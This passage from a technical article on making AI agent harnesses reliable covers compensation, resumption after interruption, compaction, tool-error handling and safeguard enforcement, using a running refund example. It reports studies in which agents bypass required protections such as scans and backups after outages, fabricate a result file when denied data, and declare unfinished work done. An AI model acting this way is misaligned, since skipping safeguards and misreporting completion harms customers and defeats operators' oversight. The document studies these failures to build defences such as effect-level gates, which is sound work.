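RAC's rules would also work badly for the refund run. After a permanent failure, its current version cancels every earlier action, so a failure at refund 17 would make it try to reverse 16 correct refunds. Its retries carry no idempotency keys, so they can create duplicates. If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the action as having had no external effect, which is harmless for a command that prints text but wrong for an email.

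Compensating for an action can do damage if the harness doesn't know whether the action took effect. If the harness "reverses" refund 17 when the refund never went through, it charges a customer who has received nothing. Trofimov and Novikov list this as a distinct kind of error. The harness should find out what happened before it compensates, or use a cancellation tool that checks this automatically.

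### Holding back what cannot be undone

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, avoid some of these problems by delaying actions. Their system groups related actions into a transaction and treats each action according to its type:

- It carries out reversible actions immediately, such as a refundable booking, and compensates for them if the transaction fails.
- It stores changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, and applies them when the transaction succeeds.
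- It holds irreversible actions, such as emails, until the transaction succeeds.

Before completing a transaction, Atomix stops adding actions to it and waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish. This prevents one agent from acting on information that another is about to change. In the refund run, each customer could have a separate transaction. Each confirmation email would wait until that customer's refund had succeeded, and a failure at customer 17 would not affect the first 16.

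Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 workflows that requested an email and later had to be abandoned. Atomix sent none of the emails, while saga-style compensation sent 400, because cancelling a workflow cannot recall a sent message. Both sent all 500 emails from workflows that succeeded. Atomix depends on correct labels, and it sent 300 of the 500 emails when the researchers deliberately mislabelled them. Two simpler methods also sent no emails from abandoned workflows once configured specifically for email, so Atomix's main advantage over them is that it needs less code for each tool.

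For some effects, the best available compensation leaves part of the harm in place.

| Effect | Possible compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | Cancel it | Perhaps a cancellation fee |
| Duplicate charge | Refund it | The customer was without the money for a time |
| Non-refundable flight | None | The cost of the ticket |
| Email | Send a correction | The recipient may have read and acted on the first message |
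| Offer to a supplier | Withdraw it | Anything the supplier did in response |

An agent can't always delay an action. Trofimov and Novikov point out that an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to learn the reply. Transactions also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions in separate systems both happen. If Atomix releases the first and the second fails permanently, it can only stop and report which one went out, unless both systems support a shared procedure for committing together. Ordinary email servers and most web services don't support one.

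## Resuming an interrupted task: what the agent still knows

Idempotency keys and lookups can stop the shop from paying customer 17 twice, but the resumed agent still has 23 customers to serve. It can do this properly only if it knows what is done, what is uncertain and what remains. Most experiments test this knowledge indirectly, by interrupting a task, letting an agent resume it with more or less information about the earlier work, and checking whether it finishes.

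### What an interruption costs

*ContinuityBench* (2026) builds on the existing benchmarks τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and AppWorld (in which agents operate simulated apps). It first runs each task without interruption. It then stops a run at a chosen point and resumes the task in the live environment, with the earlier changes still in place. The resumed agent receives either no information about the earlier work, a structured summary of it, or that summary plus the full history of actions. *ContinuityBench* judges success using the original benchmark's scoring.

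Interruption lowered average success with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash from 41.7% to 28.0%, a relative drop of about a third. Resuming from a summary alone beat resuming from the summary with full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that a summary alone is better, because a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 18 tosses about a quarter of the time. It also does not support the assumption that more history always helps.

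*ContinuityBench* also names three patterns of failed recovery. Taken at face value, the names suggest problems like these in a customer-service or refund task:

- Conversational frame drift: the agent loses the thread of a conversation, and perhaps greets a customer again in the middle of a complaint.
- Recovery churn: the agent uses up its actions working out where it is, for instance by looking up all 16 finished refunds again and again.
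- Over-steering from richer context: the agent follows the old history too closely, and perhaps continues with a plan that no longer fits the situation.

An earlier test is harder because the agent inherits work that has already gone wrong. In *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), the agent company Letta ran a weak model, GPT-4o mini, on Terminal-Bench tasks and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then started from what those runs had left behind. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% on the ordinary benchmark. Some of the gap may exist because leaving out the tasks GPT-4o mini could solve removed the easiest ones.

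The models also ranked differently at recovery than from a clean start. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best clean-start score, 34.8%, but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 came first despite scoring only 20.2% from a clean start. These models are now several generations old, so the ranking is no guide to choosing one today. But the change in ranking suggests that a standard benchmark score can mislead someone who needs an agent to take over damaged work.

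Letta found that more information made recovery worse. The altered environment alone lowered success, a summary of the failed actions lowered it further, and the full history gave the worst results. A later experiment on coding tasks had the opposite result. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at its first code edit, its first test result, or its first edit after a failed test. This produced 181 partly finished repositories from 75 tasks. Three models then resumed each one with the files alone, or with the files plus a raw log, a free-form summary or structured notes. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of events (actions and tool results) that the successor needed.

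| Successor | Files only | With raw log | With summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 events | 52.5%, 41 events | 51.4%, 53 events | 50.8%, 55 events |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 39 events |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 events | 49.2%, 73 events | 43.6%, 123 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

All three successors succeeded most often with the raw log. The gains from notes were clear only for Devstral and could be due to chance for the other two. The saving in effort was more consistent. Even the raw log reduced the total tokens processed because the successor explored less, though the log made the first prompt about nine times as long as the notes did.

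The two experiments may disagree because they used different kinds of history. Letta's histories all ended in failure, while 61 of the 181 repositories that KC and Budathoki handed over already contained a correct solution. KC and Budathoki also told the successor agents to treat the hand-over as historical evidence and to check the repository before relying on it. The newer models could also explain part of the difference. A server crash that interrupts sound work, as at refund 17, looks more like the coding experiment, so the harness should probably give the resumed agent access to the log.

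### Progress files, task lists and commits

An agent can also prepare for an interruption by leaving notes for its successor. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes how to do this in software projects that outlast a single context window. The first session writes four things:

- a list of the features the finished program needs;
- a script that starts the program;
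- a progress file;
- a first commit, which is a saved version of the files in the version-control system Git.

The list for a copy of Anthropic's chat website had more than 200 features, each with steps for testing it and initially marked as failing. In every later session, the agent works towards the goal in small steps, updates the notes and leaves the code clean enough for someone else to build on.

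ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), an account of the same system, also describes the routine that opens each session. The agent reads the Git history and the progress file, picks the most important unfinished feature, starts the program and runs a basic test before changing anything. The notes record only what the agent believed when the previous session ended, so the test can reveal that something it thought was working is broken. Anthropic kept the feature list in JSON, a rigid data format, because the model was less likely to rewrite or delete entries in JSON than in ordinary text.

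This design responds to two failures that Anthropic saw with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent tended to attempt the whole program at once and run out of context, so in the next session it found a half-built feature and had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, the agent might start a new session, see that much was already built, and declare the job done. As ZenML points out, Anthropic published no completion rates or comparisons, so we don't know how much each file contributes.

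Some parts of the design, such as the context resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, addressed problems with particular models. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic removed other parts one at a time and found that Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without dividing the work into single features. A separate planning step still helped, because without it the agent built a less complete program. The notes have changed too. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, the company's coding agent once relied on a single file for memory and guidance, and can now also use built-in memory and saved artifacts. Any model needs some lasting record, because even a very capable one can't remember a session that never entered its context.

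A task list for refunds needs at least three statuses: "not started", "sent, result unknown" and "paid, with receipt". Two are enough for coding, where a feature either passes or fails and an agent that is unsure can run the test again. But a blank beside customer 17 doesn't show whether the money has gone out, and paying again to find out isn't safe. The harness can fill in the statuses from the event log instead of relying on the model's notes.

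### What compaction does to a running task

An agent can lose track of its task without crashing, because compaction replaces its history with a summary while it works. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured the effect at 590 points where a harness compacted an agent's history in AppWorld. At each point, they restored the apps to the same state and ran the agent several times from the context before compaction and several times from the new summary, for up to five actions per run. MiniMax-M3 both acted as the agent and wrote the summaries.

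The summary made the next action more likely to fail, adding 0.108 blocked or erroneous actions at that step, or about one for every nine continuations. From the second action on, the agent also repeated more of its earlier calls. AppWorld lets an agent look up most lost information again, so the agent seems to have lost track of its progress in the task rather than access to the facts. However, Min and colleagues could not fully separate the effects of missing information from those of distorted or poorly used information.

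Summaries also made it harder for the agent to recognise that it had finished. At the last decision before the end of a run, the researchers sampled the agent's next action under different versions of the history. With the context limited to 2,000 tokens, the agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples when it had a summary, compared with 66.6% when it had the full history and 77.2% when it had only the most recent messages. In the refund run, an agent that fails to notice it has finished might start issuing payments again.

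Other results suggest that compaction does little harm. *You don't need long context* compared frequent compaction with keeping the full history on six benchmarks of long tasks. Compaction changed the success rate by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the benchmark and the limit. Even when the harness discarded the conversation after every action and kept only a short description of the state, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on Terminal-Bench.

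These small changes are compatible with the average of 56.7% that Chen and colleagues measured after compaction. Their agent had already solved every task reliably, so success could only fall. In an average over all tasks, by contrast, a task lost through compaction can be offset by another that happens to succeed. Chen and colleagues also had an outside model write the summaries, while in *You don't need long context* the working model wrote its own notes.

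Agents can forget a great deal without their average success rate falling. In Chen and colleagues' coding tasks, agents that resumed after an early cut succeeded 64.0% of the time with a summary and 66.7% with no history, because they could read the files. Forgetting may show up only as extra work. *T1* (2026), a paper on training a command-line agent, reports that a mismatched setting once made 98.3% of full summaries fail. The agents kept earning rewards, but they repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 to 30 turns. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) likewise found that agents fetch dropped facts again, which uses up their budget.

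### Asking the agent what it knows

Task success is therefore a poor measure of state reconstruction. An agent with no memory can succeed by rereading its files. Failure can also occur when the agent knows what has been done, because the remaining work is too hard or the environment is damaged. *ContinuityBench* and Letta infer knowledge from success, and KC and Budathoki use effort as well. The repeated and blocked actions that Min and colleagues counted are more direct evidence, but an agent may also repeat a lookup out of caution.

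A few experiments directly test what an agent remembers. In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document in pieces, compacted its memory along the way and then had to state twelve facts from the text. It recalled between 33% and 56% of them when each summary overwrote the last, and about 95% when it could retrieve the original text. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) showed a coding agent ten facts once, such as a rollback deadline, then deleted the file that held them and inspected the later summaries. With the ordinary harness, 106 summaries contained none of the facts. Two others contained all ten after one of the agent's searches accidentally brought them back into context, but the facts were gone again one summary later.

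Those tests cover fixed facts, but a resumed agent must also know how far its task has progressed. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring that. In some of its 739 synthetic continuation tasks, one agent has already changed the address on an order, and the next must report the order's state without changing the address again. The scoring checks the report and the tool-call record separately.

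Across six models, replacing a recent transcript with structured notes of the same length raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but the share of cases with the right number of updates stayed at about 95%. In 19 tasks where the notes plainly recorded the finished update, the agents still repeated it in two of 114 continuations. Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 met every requirement in only 57.9% of the continuation tasks, compared with 85.3% when Li and colleagues supplied the correct state directly.

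The outcome of the address change was known, but that of refund 17 is not. Suppose the harness has resumed from an eligible checkpoint with its log intact, and the agent has not yet acted. A direct test would be to ask a copy of the agent these questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Risk if the agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers certainly have their refund? | 1 to 16 | It pays someone twice or leaves someone out |
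| Does customer 17 have a refund? | Unknown: the request went out and no reply came | "No" invites a second payment, and "yes" a confirmation of money that may never arrive |
| What exactly did the request contain? | £38.50 on order 1017, with the key refund-request-17 | A resend differs from the original |
| Who has received a confirmation email? | 1 to 16 | A customer gets two emails or none |
| What remains? | Settle refund 17, then its email and tick; all of 18 to 40 | The run stops early or repeats work |
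| What is forbidden? | Editing orders, adding names, confirming before a refund | It finishes the list by breaking a rule |
| How much of the budget is left? | 351 tool calls; 6 hours 50 minutes | It runs out halfway through a refund |

The measure of state reconstruction uses the counts of correct and false statements in these answers. The tester should also ask what evidence supports each answer, because an agent that guesses "unknown" gives the same reply as one that has read the log entry. The questions are worth repeating after each compaction, since a fact included in one summary may be missing from the next.

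When an answer is wrong, the tester can check whether the agent's context contained the fact. If the amount of refund 17 is missing, the summary or the hand-over notes need repair. If the amount is there but the agent misstates it, a clearer layout or a better model may help. An agent may also answer every question correctly and still pay customer 17 again, like the two agents that repeated the address change. Better notes won't reliably prevent that, so the harness has to block a second payment while the first is unresolved.

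## What agents do after a tool fails, and when it is unsafe

An agent that knows where its task stands can still respond badly when a tool call fails. The right response depends on the kind of error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes four kinds, shown here with examples from the refund run.

| Kind of error | Example | Right response | Risk of a wrong response |
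|---|---|---|---|
| Passing fault | The order database is too busy to answer a lookup | Repeat the same call | The agent gives up on a customer it could have served |
| Repairable request | The refund tool rejects "£38.50" because it accepts only numbers | Correct what the error names and call again | The agent resends the same bad request until its budget runs out |
| Refusal | The payment service denies access to one customer's account | Stop and tell a person | The agent looks for a way around the refusal |
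| Unclear error | A script ends with an error code and no explanation | Find out more first | The agent treats it as one of the other kinds |

An agent should repeat a failed call only when doing so is safe. It can repeat a lookup because a lookup changes nothing. The timeout at refund 17 also looks like a temporary fault, but the refund may already have gone through, so the agent needs either to use an idempotency key or to check the refund's status before it tries again.

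### How the error reaches the model

A harness normally adds an error to the conversation as the tool's output. Woo and colleagues tested whether presenting the same error differently would change the agent's next action. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, small by current standards.

Their first experiment tested six models on 60 invented scenarios with read-only tools. When the error stayed in the tool's output, five of the six repeated the call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did. The same five corrected a fixable request in 2% to 80% of cases. When the harness instead deleted the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's message, those five chose the right action almost every time. Adding a sentence of advice, such as that a retry should work, also helped most models. But moving the error without that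 advice made two models worse at stopping after a refusal.

Llama models rarely stopped when the failed call was deleted, even with the advice included. Llama 3.3 70B stopped after 95% of refusals when the error stayed in the tool's output, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. When the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it, the model stopped every time. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B never stopped in 60 attempts, even when told not to call any tool again, but it stopped 59 times when a new message followed the failed call. Woo and colleagues don't claim to know what happens inside the model. For the other models, keeping or deleting the failed call made almost no difference on the invented scenarios.

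The researchers also inserted errors at 30 points in real coding sessions. A note in a new message raised the share of correct next actions from about 21% to 56% with one Qwen model, and from about 23% to 58% with another. That is a large gain from rearranging text, but more than 40% of the next actions were still wrong.

Woo and colleagues tested whether better next actions lead to more finished tasks by building a layer that recognises errors by their wording and adds the note automatically. On the ToolMaze benchmark, it raised the pass rate after open errors by 14.2 percentage points with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points with larger ones. It had no measurable effect on a second benchmark. The layer gave correct advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's open errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A client program that was given the type of every injected fault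 scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice in the tool's output, where advice had worked less well. Tool builders could therefore probably help more by labelling their errors than harness builders could by rewording them.

The layer made the clearest difference when a coding agent had to fetch data, write a result file and test it, but the data service denied access. With the layer, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs, and in 5 it wrote a result file, which it must have made up because it never received the data. The sample is small, with one agent and six tasks, but a made-up result file is a clear case of false completion.

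The same layer would be dangerous in the refund run because it can't distinguish a lookup from a payment. After a temporary fault, its advice is that repeating the call should succeed. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting that advice to calls that are safe to repeat.

### Why plausible wrong output can do more harm than a crash

All of these responses require the agent to notice that something has failed. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, to test what happens when the failure is hidden. Each task has one version without faults and four with them. An open fault returns an error message, while a hidden fault returns correctly formatted output that makes no sense, such as a negative stock count. Either kind can affect only the first call to the tool or every call.

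Zhu and colleagues tested nine models and counted it as a recovery when the agent retried after a temporary fault, found another way to do the task, or stopped because there was none. The table gives the average recovery rates when the prompt warned that tools might fail.

| | Passing fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Open error | 81% | 38% |
| Hidden error | 28% | 18% |

A single retry would have fixed a passing fault of either kind, so the drop from 81% to 28% comes mostly from agents accepting bad output as true. Permanent faults are harder even when they are open, because the agent has to find a substitute tool or recognise that none exists. Agents did best on tasks with one simple substitute, and worse on tasks with no alternative or with many branches to search.

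Some models did much better when warned to consider whether each output made sense, and to stop and report if no approach worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on tasks with a temporary hidden fault rose from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. Both models succeeded on more than 70% of tasks without faults. Agents can evidently catch some of these errors but often don't look for them.

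ToolMaze's hidden errors are also easier to catch than many real ones, because they contain contradictions, impossible values or missing fields. If an order system reported £38.05 instead of £38.50, nothing in its reply would look odd, and the agent could find the error only by checking a second record. Like ReliabilityBench, ToolMaze returns its errors without running the tool, so a retry is always safe.

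*AgentCheck* shows the same gap between open and hidden faults. It tested five agent configurations on twelve types of fault, running each configuration ten times per type. When a tool failed to run properly, the configurations passed an average of 8.6 to 10 of the ten tests, depending on the type of fault. When a tool returned bad data, they passed an average of 4.2 to 5.2.

A model's reply can fail in the same way as a tool's. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes software that alters the model's replies before they reach the agent. It can replace a reply with a server error, delay it, empty it, garble it, or cut it to 30% of its length. Cutting replies short lowered accuracy more than server errors or timeouts did. Ordinary code detects a server error and retries, but a shortened reply still looks like a reply, so the next step uses it. Truncation was correctly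 diagnosed in only 4.3% of cases, partly because developers tended to blame the model's ability.

Suppose the agent in the refund run asks the order system for the list of 40 customers and receives only the first 12. It might refund all 12 correctly, find nobody left on its list and report the task complete. A crash at the same point would have delayed the refunds, but somebody would have known about it. The harness can detect an incomplete list by comparing its length with a total from another source.

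People nevertheless report open errors most often. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, classified 57,240 discussion threads from public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol. In the mix of faults they derived from these threads, 71.2% were open errors, 19.1% were wrong or unusable content without an error message, and 9.7% were delays or missing replies. The true share of hidden errors is probably higher, because people can report only the failures they notice.

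Iannillo and colleagues then injected this mix into 450 agent runs. A second model rated how well the agents did their tasks, and its average rating fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet between 88% and 97% of the runs ended normally, depending on the model and framework, so a monitor that checked only for crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage. The test was deliberately harsh, since more than nine in ten of the faults were permanent, and a permanently broken tool may leave an agent with no way to do the task well.

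### Whether the model or the architecture matters more

To make an agent cope better with faults, a developer can change the model or the software around it. AgentChaos concludes that architecture, not the model, determines robustness. It tested several systems with four models and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each lost under faults. These are the losses on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

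| System | How it works | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Seed 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Fixed pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate between agents | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between agents | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated revision | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The fixed pipeline was the most fragile system with every model. It lost at least about twice as much as any other system, while switching models within a system changed the loss by less than seven points. The developers say the ranking is identical for all four models, but in their own figures EvoMAC lost the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and more than MAD and AutoGen with each of the other models. The results support avoiding a pipeline that never revisits its work, but they don't show which of the other three designs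 is best. Even the sturdier designs collapsed when a fault affected every model call.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains why a pipeline is fragile. The researchers injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems and measured the share of previously solved tasks that each system still solved. One fault made the plan impossible to carry out. MetaGPT, which passes work from one agent to the next, kept 44% of its solved tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56% with GPT-5. Table-Critic, in which a judge sends faulty work back for revision, kept more than 89% with either model. Switching to the better model therefore raised MetaGPT's share by 12 points, but Table-Critic's was still at least 33 points higher. The revision loop may not account for the whole gap, because MetaGPT wrote programs while Table-Critic answered questions about tables, and plans may be easier to repair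 in one kind of work than in the other.

A stronger model can make a system more vulnerable to a fault. Another fault changed the instructions for Table-Critic's judge so that it would trust all incoming work without checking it, then added errors to that work. With GPT-5, the system still solved only 6.32% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, compared with 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 obeyed the bad instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work anyway. Because the test is designed so that disobeying the instruction helps, the result is a poor reason to prefer a weaker model. But it shows that a safeguard written only as an instruction to a model is lost if the instruction is wrong.

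Iannillo and colleagues tested two sizes of the same open model, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks. Under faults, the larger model didn't keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one did. It also finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% compared with 95.6%), though that difference could be due to chance. Some frameworks handled faults better than others, but the researchers call the evidence for this only suggestive.

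Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size. Across six open models, each tenfold increase in parameters was associated with 17.85 points more success on tasks without faults, but only 4.88 points more recovery. The models come from different developers, so differences in training may explain part of the trend.

Other evidence, however, suggests that the choice of model matters. In *AgentCheck*, Gemini passed 96 of 120 tests in each of two agent designs, while the DeepSeek configuration passed 105 and the Llama configuration 77. ToolMaze's warning also had a large effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro but a small effect on some other models.

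The type of fault may explain most of these results. Software can detect a malformed call, a missing reply or a duplicate message, then retry or filter it without the model's help. In MAS-FIRE, retries and format checks repaired every malformed tool call they detected. When messages were duplicated or misdirected, MetaGPT's fixed filtering rules let it still solve more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without the fault. An invented fact in a well-formed message passes such checks, so a model has to notice it. Under that fault, MetaGPT still solved only 45% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. The architecture also matters here, because it determines whether the model gets a chance to check the message again.

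### When the fault is in the model itself

Retrying makes sense if the model is sound and something outside it has failed. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a memory error damages the model. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight (one of the learned numbers that determine the model's output). They flipped two because the error-correcting memory in modern AI processors repairs single-bit errors. The weight stayed damaged for the whole run, so every retry used the same damaged model. The study covered 6,814 runs, more than 4,300 of them with a fault.

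The researchers measured recovery on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents several turns and so a chance to correct themselves. Some faults caused runaway output, in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its limit. This occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulty runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from it. Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls, completing the task in 24.4% of such cases with Qwen3.6-27B, 25.9% with Qwen3.8-27B and 3.3% with Granite4.1-30B. When they succeeded, they had either noticed that the intended change had not happened or compared the call with the tool's description and corrected the mismatch.

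The zero for runaway output is due to the harness as much as the model. A turn of repeated tokens contains no valid action, so AgentDojo's software ended the run for lack of progress. A harness that recognised the repetition, reloaded the weights and retried the turn might do better, but the researchers didn't test one. The recovery rates for malformed calls should also be compared with a baseline, because in one comparison the undamaged Qwen3.6-27B completed only 56% of AgentDojo's tasks.

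Runaway output is easy to detect, and with Qwen3.6-27B it accounted for 96% of the extra tokens that faulty runs produced. Other faults were harder to detect because the model stayed fluent and its tool calls stayed valid, but the calls contained a wrong number or sent a message to the wrong person. If a damaged model sends £385.00 instead of £38.50, the call has the correct format and the payment service may well accept it. The harness can catch the error only by comparing the payment with the order before the money moves.

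### When the task succeeds without its protections

The most dangerous recovery may be one that reaches the goal by skipping a required safeguard. Suppose the shop requires a fraud check before each refund, and the checking service goes down at customer 23. The agent could wait, use another approved check or hand the case to a person. It could also pay the refund without a check. The customer would receive the right amount and the run would meet the goal *G*, so the violation would be detected only by testing the conditions *I*, which apply throughout the run.

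Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often agents drop a protection in this way. They gave seven models twelve tasks, each with a stated protection: keeping a copy of a file before changing or deleting it, scanning a file and confirming authorisation before uploading it, or validating access before querying a database. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three conditions (no outage, a randomly placed outage, and an outage of the service that provided the protection), for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged whether the protection was kept by checking the actual files, uploads and queries, not the agent's report.

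| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection dropped after an outage | All runs with lost protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage | 251 | None possible | 33.5% |
| Random outage | 247 | 9 (3.6%) | 37.2% |
| Outage of the protective service | 249 | 41 (16.5%) | 49.4% |

Of the 50 runs in which an agent dropped a protection after an outage, 39 still completed the task. A test that checked only the result would have counted those 39 as successful recoveries.

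The gap between 41 and 9 partly reflects how often the agent encountered the outage, because a random outage may not affect the protective service. In the column for all runs, lost protection was 15.9 percentage points more common when the protective service was down than when there was no outage, close to the 16.5% that the researchers traced directly to the outage. A larger problem is that agents ignored the safeguard in a third of the runs in which nothing failed.

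The models differed widely in whether they kept their protections when the protective service failed. DeepSeek Flash kept them in all 36 runs with an outage. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after an outage, but only because it often hadn't been using one. It worked unprotected from the start in 25 of 36 runs and completed no task with its protections intact. The outage raised the rate of lost protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus and by 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro is larger than DeepSeek Flash but did worse, so a more capable model isn't automatically safer. Several of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest current agents.

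A second experiment, with four models and 1,296 runs, tested possible explanations. Consecutive outages made DeepSeek V4 Pro drop protections more often, in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and 20 of 36 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend, dropping them in 13 runs after one failure and 11 after three. What agents learned about the safeguard's status also made little difference. They dropped protections in 43 of 143 runs when they learned it had failed, 44 of 143 when they learned it was incomplete and 48 of 142 when they learned its status was unknown.

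Better evidence didn't reliably help either. In some runs the agent could verify a signed record of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs the verification tool correctly reported that it was not, and the agent went ahead with unprotected operations anyway. Every loss followed a new reply that the model wrote after being told of the failure, so the unsafe call had not already been sent when the safeguard failed.

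Woo and colleagues influenced agents' behaviour by changing where the error appeared and telling the agent what to do next. Ma and colleagues instead varied the reported status and the proof behind it, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. A clear instruction to stop might have prevented some of the losses, but it would be unwise to depend on one, because agents ignored a stated safeguard in a third of the runs without an outage.

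### Attaching protections to effects

Instructions usually describe a safeguard as one step in a planned sequence, such as scanning a file, confirming authorisation and then uploading it. If the scanner fails and the agent finds another way to finish the task, it can skip the scan. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues' ARGUS system attaches the safeguard to the effect, so any upload, by any tool and for any reason, requires a scan and an authorisation that are valid when the upload happens.

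Before an action *a* in state *s*, ARGUS uses a set of rules *P*, written by the system's operator, to find every condition that applies. Call this set *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*). It then works out which conditions the current evidence *E* doesn't support:

*U* = {*o* in *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : *o* has no valid evidence in *E* for state *s*}.

The action can go ahead only if *U* is empty. A failed scan leaves the scan condition in *U*. The agent can remove it only by producing new evidence, with the same tool or a different one, not by changing its plan.

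A scan counts as evidence only for the exact contents that the scanner read, so editing the file afterwards makes the scan invalid. A backup counts if an identical, separate copy of the original exists, whichever tool made it. An authorisation that the agent obtained before the scanner failed remains valid, so the agent needn't start again.

An agent can also submit a whole recovery plan for checking. For files and uploads, ARGUS tries the plan on copies, which catches steps in the wrong order. For example, a plan that edits a file before copying it leaves a backup but loses the original, which the same two actions in the opposite order would preserve. ARGUS also rechecks the conditions immediately before each step that has a real effect, in case they have changed.

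In the refund run, the shop could require a fraud check for the order and amount before every payment, and block the payment if an earlier one for the same refund request has an unknown outcome. The second condition would stop a repeat payment to customer 17 even if the agent switched from the refund tool to an ordinary bank transfer, as long as the same rules covered the transfer tool. Xu's harness blocks actions without valid permission by default. These conditions would extend that blocking to actions that are generally permitted but lack a required safeguard.

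Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in another 864 runs, using four models and the same twelve tasks. In half the runs, the first three calls to the main protective service failed. A third of all runs had no enforcement, a third had a gate that blocked unprotected effects, and a third had the gate plus guidance on how to recover. The agents lost protection 97 times in the 288 runs without enforcement and never in the 576 runs with the gate.

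Ma and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations is the expected result when a gate covers every route to an effect. The result shows that the gate worked in these tasks but doesn't predict a failure rate in a real deployment. The change in task completion is more informative, because a gate that blocked everything would also prevent every violation.

During outages, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks without enforcement but kept the protections intact in only 19. When the gate blocked the unsafe route, the model took a safe one that had been available all along and completed nearly all the tasks safely. GPT-4o mini often got stuck when blocked. It completed only 9 of 35 tasks with the gate alone and 21 of 33 when it also received guidance, though this improvement is uncertain because results varied widely between tasks. With guidance, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of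 35, while Qwen Plus gained less.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from telling the agent which conditions were missing and how to meet them, not from checking whole plans. ARGUS approved only 23 plans in the entire experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. A developer could therefore start with the gate and clear messages, and add plan checking later.

Approvals can also expire while an agent is recovering. Ma and colleagues tested this with 448 scripted cases, adding payments to the three original kinds of task. In 224 of them, the final action relied on authority that was no longer valid or that the system could not confirm.

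Two versions of ARGUS each received 112 of these actions. The basic version relied on the authority it had recorded at the start and allowed all 112. The other version checked the current authority before each effect and rejected all 112, but still allowed recovery where the authority remained valid. In one payment case, raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, although the new fee was within the permitted limit. Fixed scripts chose the actions and the payments went to a local test ledger, so these cases test the gate and not an agent's judgement.

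ARGUS protects only the operations that pass through it. Somebody also has to write its rules, and a missing or mistaken rule would let a harmful action through. The test tasks ran on local files, uploads and databases, and the agents always had an equivalent safe route available. The tests therefore don't show what agents do without one, as might happen if a shop's only approved fraud check stayed down all night.

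The gate also can't determine whether refund 17 was paid. It can block a second payment, but if the payment service never reports the outcome of the first, the agent can't safely finish the refund, and the harness needs a rule for when to stop trying.

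## When to stop unfinished work

Missing evidence about refund 17 is one of six kinds of reason for an agent to stop before its task is finished.

| Reason | In the refund run | Who can detect it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget spent | The run reaches 400 tool calls at refund 31 | The harness, by counting | Which limit, the amount used, any action still open |
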